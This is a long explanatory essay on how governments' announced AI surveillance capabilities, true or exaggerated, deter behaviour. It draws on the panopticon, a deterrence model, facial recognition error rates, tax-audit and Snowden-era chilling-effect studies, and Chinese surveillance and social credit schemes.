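# How Claims About AI Surveillance and Enforcement Give States Power

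## How a claimed power to watch or punish can change behaviour

After protesters and police clashed in New Delhi in July 2026, a senior officer promised that police would identify everyone involved, and police sources credited AI-enabled cameras across the district with the identification work (The Pioneer, *AI cameras help police identify suspects in CJP protest violence*, 2026). People who had been in the crowd, or were thinking of joining another, had little way to find out how much of that work the cameras could do.

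The officer's statement is an example of an announced capability, which is a power to detect, identify or punish that a state says it has or will soon have, whether or not it does. Governments made such statements about informers and wiretaps long before AI, and people have always had to act on what they thought the state could see. Announcing a capability is different from possessing it or deploying it. Possession means that the state owns a system that works to some degree, and deployment means that it uses the system on people for more than testing. A state can deploy a system without announcing it, or announce one that it owns but has not deployed.

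In Delhi, it was hard to tell how the equipment related to the announcement. Two days after the first report, *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026) described four facial recognition units at the entrances and exits of the protest. Police sources said the units compared faces only with existing police records, such as those of wanted people and known offenders, and had no access to Aadhaar, the national identity database. On that description, the units could not identify a protester with no police record. Police were also asking the public to inform on people, and newspaper readers could not tell whether the camera network in the first announcement had other ways of finding names.

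### True claims, exaggerations, promises and empty threats

Some announcements about surveillance are true. In July 2026 the British government told the House of Lords that it was spending over £11 million on 40 new live facial recognition units, according to Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* (2026). A sceptic can check a purchase like this against public accounts, though the accounts will not show how well the units work or how often police use them.

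An exaggerated claim overstates what a real system can do. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace interviewed staff at security agencies around the world and found that agencies often present their systems as more powerful than they are, according to *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024). *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that vendors may overstate the reliability of what they sell to governments, so a minister can repeat an exaggeration in good faith.

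Other claims are promises about the future. Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, said that her vision as justice secretary had been to achieve with AI what Jeremy Bentham attempted with his panopticon, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". UnHerd (2026) dates the remark to December 2025. Scottish Legal News' *Home secretary dreams of AI-powered 'panopticon'* reports that when peers raised it in the Lords, a government spokesman denied any plan for mass surveillance. Nobody can yet show such a promise to be false, and it can still affect people today, because software that does not yet exist may later search the photographs, posts and footage they leave now.

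An empty threat is one that the speaker cannot or does not intend to carry out. A threat can be empty for only some of the people who hear it. If an officer tells a crowd that software will identify everyone there, but the software only has the faces of wanted people on file, the threat is empty for anyone who is not wanted.

### Bentham's panopticon

Mahmood was referring to a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described in *Panopticon*, a series of letters he wrote in 1787, based on his brother's plan for a building. The cells form a ring around the inspector's lodge. Blinds cover the lodge's windows, and partitions inside block light that would show whether anyone was there. Bentham also suggested running a thin tin tube to each cell, so that the inspector could speak to one prisoner without the others knowing he was busy.

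Bentham's ideal was for every inmate to be watched at every instant. Since that is impossible, the next best thing was that the inmate "should conceive himself to be so", with reason to believe it and no way to find out otherwise. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later summarised Bentham's principle as the idea that power should be "visible and unverifiable". The prisoner can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is watching.

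Retellings of Bentham's panopticon often omit his insistence, in the fifth letter, that each man should actually be under inspection for as much of the time as possible. One reason he gives is that inmates try a slight offence, then a larger one if nothing happens, and so learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". In the next letter, he says the advantage of his design is the inspector's "apparent omnipresence" combined with the ease of his real presence. A state that announces cameras but watches nobody lacks the real inspection that Bentham also required.

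Bentham's idea about prisons may not apply in the same way to a whole society. *Panopticon* argues for a design and contains no measurements of how prisoners behaved. *On the undecidability of the Panopticon detection problem* (2021) notes that Bentham's inmates all know of the building and its purpose, while modern surveillance is often covert. A hidden camera may gather evidence, but it cannot deter people who have not heard of it, so a state that wants to deter them has to announce its surveillance. Citizens can also talk to each other, whereas Bentham's prisoners never saw one another and so could not learn that a neighbour had broken a rule and got away with it. Bentham also wanted the prison open to curious members of the public, who would catch a negligent or cruel keeper, but security agencies seldom allow such inspection. Belief can still stand in for observation outside a prison,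 but evidence is needed to show how strong this effect is among millions of people who can share their experiences.

### When a person refrains

A simple condition makes the mechanism more exact. A person refrains from an act when

p × s > b

Here p is the perceived probability of detection, meaning how likely the person thinks it is that someone will notice the act and trace it to them. The harm they expect from the punishment if they are caught is s, and the benefit they get from the act is b.

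Suppose a woman values going to a protest at 1, and the punishment she fears is the loss of a job worth 50 on the same scale. She stays at home if she thinks the chance of detection is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. If her estimate is 1 per cent, she goes. If an announcement raises it to 3 per cent, she stays at home, even though she still thinks there is a 97 per cent chance that nobody will trace her. When the punishment is severe, a state can therefore deter people by convincing them that it sees slightly more than they had supposed, without convincing them that it sees everything.

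An announcement about cameras can raise p, the listener's estimate of the chance of being caught. Adding a penalty, such as dismissal or a place on a list, can raise s, the listener's estimate of how severe the punishment would be. Neither effect requires a working machine, because both depend on what the listener believes. Bentham applied this idea to punishment as well as watching. He proposed gagging noisy prisoners and thought that the prospect of the gag would probably make its use unnecessary. Software that monitors students during online exams may be a current example. According to *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025), the data do not settle whether such monitoring prevents cheating by anything more than a placebo effect.

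*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) develops a fuller model with similar variables: how much an authority observes, how severely it punishes and how bold each individual is. If the authority observes every infraction (p = 1), people whose boldness at least equals the severity of punishment do exactly as they like, and everyone else censors themselves. However, the model's surveillance variable is what the authority actually observes, while an announcement affects what people think it observes. The paper also cites evidence that personal legal threats and assurances of government surveillance produced more self-censorship than the relevant statutes did. This fits the idea that people respond more to signs of enforcement than to the text of a law.

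A threat deters someone from an act to the extent that the act would put them at more risk than staying at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from false positives, in which a system flags people who are not its intended targets, that "compliance is no guarantee of safety". If obeying gives people little protection, the threat deters them less.

The condition can also hold for legal acts. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or action because they fear surveillance or punishment. Delhi police said that peaceful protesters had "nothing to worry about", but a peaceful protester may still suspect that the software will confuse her with someone who attacked an officer, or that police will keep her face on file. She then has her own p and s to weigh, and she may stay away from a protest she had a right to attend.

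### Individuals, groups and officials

The condition fits best where individuals decide alone, for example whether to post a critical comment. Nobody else's choice enters the calculation.

When a group needs numbers to act, each member's chance of being punished (p) and the benefit of acting (b) also depend on how many others turn up. A march of 50,000 protects each marcher, because police can hardly pursue them all, and it is likely to achieve more than a march of 500. A claim about surveillance can therefore keep people away from a protest even if most of them do not believe it, so long as each expects it to frighten the others. Bentham noticed the same dependence among prisoners. He wrote that they need "a concert among minds" to overpower a guard, and he designed the cell walls to prevent it.

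Fear also hides how many people share a grievance. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views in public because of social or political pressure. Anastasopoulos and Lian think this also misleads rulers, who can mistake calm that comes from fear for support. They count this as a hidden drawback of the "dictator's dividend", the compliance that a regime gains from fear beyond its actual ability to monitor people. The dividend comes from what they call the "panopticon bluff", the pretence that the state sees everything.

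The last audience is the officials who must carry out orders, such as making an arrest or signing a dismissal. An official who hears that the system records everything may conclude that superiors will notice any reluctance. Bentham listed as an advantage of his plan that the head keeper would control the under-keepers just as they controlled the prisoners. A state that can frighten people with software may also need fewer officials. Martin Beraja, an economist at MIT, told Olvera that AI surveillance offers the deterrent power of a patrol without the need to pay for and manage one.

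Officials can use the system for their own purposes, though. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local authorities may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate threats when leaders demand vigilance. As a result, leaders can come to believe their own claims about the system.

### Confirming a known face and searching for an unknown one

Many of these claims rest on facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces, either to find out who the person is or, as a separate task, to confirm it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that the software commonly converts each face into a numerical representation, scores how similar two of these are, and reports a match if the score passes a chosen cutoff. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

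Verification compares two faces, such as a traveller's and the one in a passport photograph. Identification compares an unknown face with every face in a gallery, and each comparison is another chance of error. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these systems, gives the expected number of false matches as roughly the number of searches times the false match rate times the size of the gallery. At a false match rate of one in a million, scanning 10,000 marchers against a watchlist of 1,000 people would give about 10 false matches. Against a gallery of 10 million residents, it would give about 100,000, or ten for each marcher. Operators can tighten the cutoff for a large gallery, but then they miss more of the people they are looking for.

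The best facial recognition systems are now accurate even when searching large galleries, provided the photographs are good. In the NIST results that the Federation of American Scientists summarises, searching 1.6 million mugshots with another mugshot produced a false match about once in 300 searches and missed a correct match about once in 2,000. Errors on that task fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Much of this improvement is lost with poorer images. A leading system that missed one match in 500 between mugshots missed about one in 30 when matching a kiosk photograph to visa images, and surveillance footage is harder still.

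Predicting who is dangerous is harder still, because there is no stored photograph to match against. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. In their view, states can use AI to confirm a suspect's identity, but do far worse when they use it to search a population for suspects. The term "AI surveillance" covers all of these tasks, so the listener has to guess which one the speaker can perform.

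### Why outsiders struggle to judge the claim

A camera that runs facial recognition can look the same as one that does not. The British peer Jenny Jones (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill Committee Stage Day 10*, objected that live facial recognition scans faces "without individuals' knowledge or consent". Unlike a driver who can see a patrol car, a marcher cannot tell whether a database search has taken place.

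Error rates are little easier to find out. The companies that build the leading systems disclose little about them and choose whether to submit to NIST's tests. The buyers may not know much more. In December 2025, when police were already using facial recognition, a British minister told the Lords that the algorithm behind it needed examining and that the government had asked the police inspectorate for an urgent report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025). Feldstein told Olvera that poor data sharing between security forces can obscure how well a supposedly sophisticated system performs. *On the undecidability of the Panopticon detection problem* proves, for two formal models, that no general procedure can decide whether any given program is a panopticon. That result covers all possible programs, so an inspector with access to one particular system may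 still learn a great deal about it, but most people who hear an announcement have no such access.

People also risk more by dismissing a true claim than by believing a false one. They may suffer s, which could mean losing a career or going to prison, rather than just giving up b. A cautious person will therefore often act as if the claim were true, even on fairly weak evidence.

A sceptic's judgement can also go out of date quickly, because real capabilities are improving fast. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) demonstrated that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities at scale, using only publicly available models and standard interfaces. According to the paper, the companies providing the models probably can't block this, since each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. A few years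 ago, a blogger might have been right to dismiss a government's threat to unmask its anonymous critics as a bluff, but the same threat could be true now.

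## Audit letters, breath tests and the Snowden disclosures: what has been measured

Tax authorities and traffic police publicised their enforcement long before anyone claimed to do it with AI, and researchers have measured the effects of that publicity. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, note that audits of all but large taxpayers cost more than they bring in. An audit is valuable mostly for the evasion it discourages, so an authority has good reason to tell people about audits.

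Using warnings to deter offences is an ordinary policy and often a legitimate one. Tax fraud and drunk driving harm other people, and a warning that works spares the offender a penalty. That defence is much weaker when people change what they look up in an encyclopedia, as some seem to have done after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In all these cases, most people had only heard of the enforcement or surveillance, so their reactions depended on what they believed about it.

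### Letters about tax audits in Uruguay

In August 2015, Uruguay's tax authority posted letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that pay value added tax (VAT). Bérgolo and colleagues had designed the letters to find out why firms respond to audits. The firms kept paper invoices, which officials could check only during an audit, so an owner who under-reported sales had reason to care how likely an audit was.

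Every firm in the trial was due to receive a letter. About 2,000 received a baseline version with general information about the tax authority. About 10,000 received the same text plus a paragraph in bold type stating the chance of an audit within three years and the usual penalty for evasion. Since both groups heard from the authority, receiving an official letter cannot by itself explain the result.

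Firms that received the extra paragraph paid 6.3 per cent more VAT over the next year than the baseline firms. Evasion in Uruguay is an estimated 26 per cent of the VAT due, so the increase is equivalent to cutting evasion by about a quarter. Payments for earlier periods also rose, by 38 per cent, as one would expect if owners thought they might soon be audited. In the second year the effect on VAT fell to less than half its earlier size and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

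The trial also tested whether the stated odds of an audit mattered. For each firm, the researchers drew 50 similar firms at random and told it what share had been audited. Two nearly identical firms could therefore receive honest estimates of 3 per cent and 20 per cent. The stated chance ranged from 2 to 25 per cent.

If owners refrain from evasion when p × s > b, a firm that reads a higher audit probability should evade less. Bérgolo and colleagues found no such pattern. Firms that read a probability between 2 and 5 per cent paid 8.8 per cent more than the baseline group, and firms that read one between 19 and 25 per cent paid 5.6 per cent more. The size of the stated penalty, which ranged from 15 to 68 per cent of the evaded tax, made no difference either.

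In a survey nine months later, owners who had received no information about audits put the chance of one at 41 per cent on average, more than three times the true rate of about 12 per cent. Owners who had received the statistics put it at 35 per cent. The letter had apparently lowered p and left s about the same, yet it still raised payments. Both tests support the same conclusion, though the survey evidence is weaker than the payment records because it covers only about 500 firms and owners had had months to forget what they read.

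Bérgolo and colleagues explain the results with a model in which people react quickly out of fear and give little weight to probability. They suggest that audits scare taxpayers the way scarecrows scare birds. A milder explanation is that the letters reminded owners about audits, which they seldom thought about. The researchers think this can explain some of their findings but not all. Some owners may also have taken a letter about audits as a hint that officials were watching them, even though the authority wrote that it had picked the recipients at random.

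One part of the experiment is more consistent with firms weighing their odds of being audited. The authority wrote to a separate group of firms that it already considered risky, and about 4,000 of them received the letter. It told half of them that it would audit 25 per cent of their group in the coming year, told the other half 50 per cent, and committed itself to doing so. The researchers estimate that the higher figure raised VAT payments by about 9 per cent, more than the whole effect of the audit paragraph in the main trial.

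They suspect that this result is spurious. It is only borderline significant, and the two halves had differed by nearly as much in the opposite direction before any letter arrived. Even so, the finding that the odds of an audit do not matter is better supported for general information about audits than for a direct threat to firms that the authority has already singled out.

### Licence-fee letters in Austria

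In *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler report a related experiment in which people in Austria who might be evading the television licence fee were sent letters with different wording. Receiving any letter substantially raised compliance, and a version that stressed a high risk of detection raised it further.

Traxler's *Can Moral Suasion Effectively Induce Compliance with the Law?* describes the other two versions, one that appealed to morals and one that reported how many people comply. Neither added a significant effect overall, but the second did help in some municipalities, depending on what people there believed about evasion.

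People probably respond strongly to any letter because it is evidence of a working capability. A household that gets one learns that the authority has its address and has noticed that it may owe a fee. A police officer who announces that cameras will identify everyone in a crowd gives each listener much less evidence that they can. The Uruguayan comparison, in which every firm had received a letter, is therefore the better guide to the effect of words about enforcement alone.

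In Austria, adding a threat to the letter increased its effect, so the wording matters. This is compatible with the Uruguayan result, because people may react to a prominent warning of high risk while ignoring a stated chance of 5 or 20 per cent.

### Breath tests in Britain

Drivers have more chances to learn from experience how strictly the law is enforced than taxpayers, who seldom find out how closely anyone is checking their returns. In Britain, the Road Safety Act of 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood and gave police the power to demand a roadside breath test. The government publicised the tests widely before they began that October.

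The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross compared casualty figures from before and after the change. In *Law, science, and accidents* (1973), he found a sharp fall in deaths and serious injuries, concentrated in the hours when people drink. They initially fell by about two-thirds on weekend nights but changed little during commuting hours, when pubs were closed. Better roads or safer cars are an unlikely explanation, because they would have helped commuters too.

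The fall also remains after adjusting statistically for traffic, rainfall and alcohol consumption. The Act accounts for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in monthly casualties, while miles driven and rainfall together account for nearly half. This small share does not make the Act's effect trivial, because traffic and weather change the monthly totals a great deal and drinking drivers cause only some of the accidents.

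Most of the benefit disappeared within a few years. Ross argued that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of being tested, then learned how rarely police tested anyone when they drove home after drinking and nothing happened.

Casualty figures cannot show what drivers believed, so it is only an inference that they learned how seldom police test. They may instead have forgotten about the tests as the publicity died down. If so, a government can repeat the campaign. But if drivers have learned that police seldom test, another campaign may do little unless police also test more drivers. The cause of the fading in Uruguay is also uncertain. Bérgolo and colleagues mention that owners may have forgotten, or may have changed their beliefs in light of later events.

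Publicity cannot explain the whole of the British fall, because the legal limit, the testing device and the police power were introduced together, and drivers who failed the test did lose their licences. The figures show what happened when a government announced a real capability and then used it sparingly.

### Wikipedia after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began to report on documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed, among other things, PRISM, a programme for collecting data from American internet companies. The US government had wanted to keep this capability secret, and it had not threatened anyone for reading about terrorism. If people became more careful about what they read, it was because they had learned that someone might be watching.

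Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for such a change in traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs, dirty bombs and al-Qaeda. He chose them from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The articles drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics on a scale from 1 to 5. They thought reading about the topics was unlikely to lead to trouble with the government, with an average score of 1.95. The average was higher, at 2.62, when they were asked whether they would avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online.

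Penney measured the change by fitting one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after, then taking the gap between them in June 2013. This gave an immediate fall of over 30 per cent.

Other factors explain much of that figure. Fighting between Israel and Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014 sent so many readers to the article on Hamas that it distorted both trend lines. Without that article, the fall is just under 25 per cent. Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15 per cent at the same time, so the disclosures could account for around 10 percentage points.

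Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles that he expected to show no chilling effect. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent. Views of a comparison group on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2 per cent, which supports his case.

A group of articles on domestic security agencies fits Penney's argument less well. After he removed two articles with extreme values, views of the group fell by about 19 per cent. Penney describes this fall as not statistically significant in his text, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, which means that a change at least this large would occur by chance about once in a hundred times if there were no real effect.

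With a correction for the similarity between consecutive months' traffic, the fall in traffic to the security articles shrinks to 7 per cent, which is no longer statistically significant, while the fall for the sensitive articles is 25 per cent. The difference between the two groups is about 7 points without the correction and 18 with it. There probably was a chilling effect, but its estimated size depends heavily on the statistical method.

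The duration of the effect is less certain still. Excluding the article on Hamas, monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the disclosures, then fell by about 26,000 a month until the data end 14 months later. Penney takes this as evidence of a long-term and possibly permanent effect. However, according to The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), his data cover only desktop views, at a time when readers were gradually moving to mobile devices. That move would produce a slow decline even if no readers were afraid. It does not explain a sudden drop in a single month well, so it weakens the evidence for a lasting effect more than the evidence for an immediate one.

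The news may also have drawn readers away from the terrorism articles. For months the main story about terrorism was about the NSA, and someone who might have looked up al-Qaeda could have been reading about Snowden instead. Penney's comparison groups do not rule this out, because a loss of interest in terrorism would also reduce readership of the terrorism articles most. He also could not tell which country readers were in, or whether they had read the same material on another site.

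The Hamas article had 1.2 million views in July 2014, a year after the disclosures, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Penney offers two explanations: the war made people curious enough to override their worries, or it brought in readers who had never been worried. Despite the chilling effect seen in ordinary months, many people still read about a group on the government's keyword list once they had a strong reason to.

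### Google searches and opinions on Facebook

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) had already used the same government list to study searches. They followed 282 search terms in eleven countries through Google Trends, which reports the relative popularity of searches. Independent raters scored the terms for sensitivity. Penney reports that the study found a 5 per cent fall for privacy-sensitive terms.

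This effect is modest, and some press reports exaggerated it. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's commentary, disputes the claim that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words". US searches for words that might interest the government had fallen slightly, while overall search volume kept growing.

Even a small fall is notable, because there was good reason to expect none. Tucker made this point in a note that Wittes published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), where she acknowledged that the revelations might not have interested most people.

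According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on searches for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" after the Snowden disclosures, though users in other countries did. This suggests that the Americans who changed their searches were worried about the government more than about privacy in general. That worry explains the foreign pattern less well, since it is hard to see why the NSA would care about such searches. People abroad may have been reacting to the idea that anyone could see what they typed.

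Traffic and search data record what people did but not why. Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, ran an experiment to study the reasons. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 participants a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against ISIS in Iraq. She wanted to know how their willingness to voice an opinion depended on whether they thought others agreed with them. The study was based on the spiral of silence theory, which holds that people who believe they are in a minority tend to keep quiet.

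In *Under Surveillance*, her article on the experiment, Stoycheff suggests that knowing one is subject to surveillance and accepting it as necessary both strengthen that tendency. Participants who supported surveillance spoke up more when they thought they were in the majority and less when they thought they were not. Those who merely tolerated it did the same, but to a lesser degree. Together these two groups made up most of the sample.

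Fear of punishment doesn't easily explain this, since supporters of surveillance presumably have the least to fear from it. They seem to have been conforming. If so, a government that persuades people its surveillance is justified may also make them more reluctant to disagree in public. The evidence is limited, because the sample was small and Stoycheff measured willingness to speak at a single moment, which may not match what people post on their own accounts.

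### Claims about computers and AI

Two of the tax trials come close to testing a claim about automated detection. In Uruguay, about 2,000 firms received a letter saying that the tax authority used data on thousands of taxpayers to find likely evaders, and that evading taxes "doubles your chances of being audited". These firms paid 7.4 per cent more VAT than the baseline group. Plain audit figures raised payments by 6.3 per cent, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

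*Location Matters* (2025) describes a trial with small businesses in three regions of Indonesia, run through 13 local tax offices. One of the letters sent to owners mentioned the increasing use of computerised audits. It also reminded them of filing deadlines and of a penalty worth about seven dollars, so any of the three could have caused a change in their behaviour.

To isolate the effect of AI, an authority would have to send two versions of a letter that differed only in whether they named an inspector or an AI system as the checker, then ask recipients how likely they thought they were to be caught. The result could go either way, because some people may think software misses nothing, while others may expect it to make so many mistakes that being honest would do little to protect them.

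AI announcements rarely include a probability. For example, a police force says that its cameras can identify protesters without saying how often they succeed. The Uruguayan results suggest that this omission does little to weaken deterrence, because owners whose letters gave a 3 per cent chance of an audit behaved like those whose letters gave 20 per cent.

Announcements probably matter most where real checking is patchy. US tax officials use computers to match the wages workers declare against employers' records, so a worker who under-reports gets a corrected bill whether or not anyone has threatened an audit. Bérgolo and colleagues chose to study Uruguayan VAT because it had no comparable matching.

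All of this evidence concerns real enforcement or surveillance, not empty threats. Uruguay's tax authority audited firms, British police tested drivers, and the NSA ran its programmes. The Uruguayan researchers took care to put only true statements in their letters. Real enforcement also sustains belief in it. Among owners who had received no audit information, those whose firms had recently been audited put the chance of another audit at 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the rest.

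People who receive a letter cannot tell at first whether its claim is true or a bluff, so they should react similarly to both. Their reactions should differ later, because a state that is bluffing has no new audits for people to remember or hear about from colleagues.

The percentages do not apply to protest or political speech, because the people studied had little to give up. Frightened Uruguayan owners paid a little more tax, and frightened Wikipedia readers skipped an article. The finding that the size of the penalty did not matter comes from tax trials with financial penalties, so it cannot be used to predict how people respond to the threat of prison or deportation.

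These people also decided mostly alone. A shop owner's chance of being audited hardly depends on whether the shop next door pays its VAT, whereas a protester's risk depends on how many others turn up. A claim that changes taxpayers' behaviour by 6 per cent could therefore have a much larger effect on a protest, or almost none if enough people expect the others to come anyway.

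## China: publicised cameras and the belief that the state sees everyone

The Uruguayan tax authority's letters contained only true statements, but Chinese police have been less careful in describing their cameras. *Inside China's Dystopian Dreams* (Mozur, 2018), a New York Times report, described authorities who regularly overstated what their systems could do. Its account of the technology is now out of date, but it is still unusually specific about how a surveillance system can differ from its public image.

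### The crossing in Xiangyang

In the summer of 2017, police in the city of Xiangyang put up cameras linked to facial recognition software at a busy crossing, along with a large outdoor screen that displayed jaywalkers' photographs, names and government ID numbers. A spokeswoman, Guan Yue, said people were excited to see their faces there until propaganda outlets told them it was a punishment. She said offenders who missed their own picture would still suffer because neighbours and colleagues would gossip.

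The screen often showed people who had crossed weeks earlier, and the authorities had only recently cut the delay to five or six days. Officials told Mozur that staff still sifted through the images and matched them to identities. Anyone looking at the screen, however, might have assumed that a computer was recognising people as they crossed.

The display made the system look more automatic than it was, but jaywalkers in Xiangyang really could be named on a billboard. In the condition p × s > b, the screen added embarrassment to s, and each new face gave passers-by a reason to raise their estimate of p. It mattered little whether software or a clerk had found the name. Mozur reports that jaywalking decreased, but he gives no figures, and volunteers were also guarding the crossing, so the screen may not account for the whole decrease.

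Railway police in Zhengzhou threatened a suspect with facial recognition glasses that could do much less than they claimed. The glasses, which the police had shown to state media, worked only if the target stood still for several seconds, and officers mostly used them to check travellers for fake identification. While questioning a suspected heroin smuggler, officers took out the glasses and told him that his answers didn't matter because they could learn everything from the glasses. The deputy chief, Shan Jun, said the man confessed because he was afraid of the technology. But Shan was promoting the equipment, and the suspect, who was in custody with 60 packs of heroin in his stomach, had other reasons to confess.

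Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Mozur that people do not know whether anyone is monitoring them, and "that uncertainty makes people more obedient". Josh Chin and Liza Lin, journalists who wrote a book on Chinese surveillance, said in a 2022 interview with China Leadership Monitor that state surveillance was at least as much a propaganda project as a technological one, and that some of its supposed capabilities were exaggerated or invented.

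Neither Chorzempa nor Chin and Lin measured how much obedience the uncertainty produces. That obedience can also fade, as it seems to have done among British drivers who discovered how rarely police gave breath tests. Mozur found that patchy enforcement of laws against offences from speeding to assault made the Chinese state feel remote from everyday life, which is one reason many people welcomed the cameras.

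### What has changed since 2018

A technology executive who worked closely with the government told Mozur that the national watch list held 20 to 30 million people, too many for the facial recognition of the time. False matches may explain why. By NIST's rule, a system with a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 25 false matches when comparing a single traveller with 25 million stored faces. Many police files were also still on paper or in spreadsheets that officials could not easily reconcile.

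The executive's judgement was soon out of date. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven weeks after Mozur's report, a city police department in Heilongjiang province signed a contract for a facial recognition system to cover at least 30 million people. The contract doesn't show how well the system worked, but facial recognition has also become much more accurate. If errors increase in proportion to the size of the database, the leading system in NIST's recent mugshot tests would make about one false match in every 20 searches of a database of 25 million faces. Results from street footage would be worse, but a police force could still use a database that large.

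Local governments are now replacing surveillance equipment from the 2010s. OODA Loop's *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* summarises a Financial Times analysis of more than a dozen procurement documents, which found that authorities are installing new AI cameras and software as Beijing pushes police towards predicting crime and unrest. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) lists inputs other than faces, such as satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services. *The party’s AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, documents the use of language models in censorship and surveillance.

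Hong Kong police switched on facial recognition across their SmartView camera network in November 2026 and publicised it within two days. Unlike the Zhengzhou glasses, this is a deployment. *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (Zhao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that officers will review whatever the system flags and that the force will keep personal data for no more than six months.

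Companies still claim the technology can do more than anyone has shown. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, the camera maker Tiandy demonstrated a device that estimates the heart rate and blood pressure of up to six people at once after about ten seconds (Albee Zhang, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, 2026). Tiandy claims the device is more than 90 per cent accurate. Other exhibits were advertised as able to assess a suspect's mental state and "risk level". A racing heart may show that someone waiting to be interrogated is nervous, but innocent people get nervous too.

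Better software has not unified the Chinese bureaucracy either. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that do the work. They describe AI platforms as a workaround that may create new vulnerabilities. The patchwork that Mozur saw therefore survives in part, though its pieces are far more capable.

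### A claim to measure loyalty

On 30 June 2022, the eve of the Communist Party's anniversary, a state science centre in Hefei posted a video about a device for testing party members. According to an accompanying text quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party*, the device combined facial expressions, brain-wave readings and skin conductivity to judge how well a person had absorbed political education. It would also gauge how far members "feel grateful to the CCP, do as it tells them and follow its lead".

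The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty* confirms that the scientists made the claim and that the post was deleted soon afterwards. Song Da'an, a sociologist based in Anhui, told Radio Free Asia that the centre had been using biotechnology to measure the loyalty of party members and officials, but Radio Free Asia's report does not say how many people the centre tested or what happened to them. Neither outlet reports any test of the system's accuracy. The signals it measured could at best show attention or agitation, so it might misjudge a loyalist who was bored or a critic who was frightened.

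The claim was aimed at party members, the people who run the state. They have careers to lose and may not want to find out whether such a machine works. Some commenters mocked the claim as "high-tech brainwashing", and the centre's post was deleted. Deleting it would make little sense if the aim was to intimidate party members. The simpler explanation is that the centre was showing off for an anniversary.

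### One score for every citizen

China does not give each citizen a single score that decides what they may do, although many people outside the country believe that an algorithm watches everyone and calculates one. *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (Drinhausen and Brussee, 2021) found that the original plan did not include such a score. Officials were trying to build digital files on whether people and companies obey the law, and government departments were struggling to share the data.

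In *China's social credit score*, Vincent Brussee describes the social credit system as fragmented, barely digitised and mainly concerned with businesses. Some cities experimented with scoring residents in the 2010s. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments. State media criticised several of these schemes, and in 2019 the central government said cities could not use scores to penalise people. Brussee concludes that the surviving schemes only offer rewards and resemble airline loyalty programmes.

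That conclusion is too mild for at least one city. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a city of a million people that they call Meritown. Under its 2019 regulations, every adult starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add to or subtract from the total. People with the lowest grade face police monitoring. During the pandemic, the city added a ten-point penalty for not wearing a mask. Petitioning the local government is legal, but 67 per cent of the political offences that immediately lower a person's grade involve it.

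Meritown's scores rely less on cameras than on records from banks and traffic police and reports from neighbourhood committee staff on matters such as how residents dispose of rubbish. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have a scheme of this type. Gerry Groot, in *Schemes, Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that in 2019 only 21 per cent of residents took part in Fuzhou's largely voluntary scheme and 5 per cent in Xiamen's, and that public awareness of both was low.

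The national blacklist of people who defy court orders or fail to pay debts has much more force, and debtors who fear it are responding to an actual punishment. Some 23 million people had been penalised by late 2019, including Wang Sicong, a billionaire's son, who could no longer fly first class or take high-speed trains.

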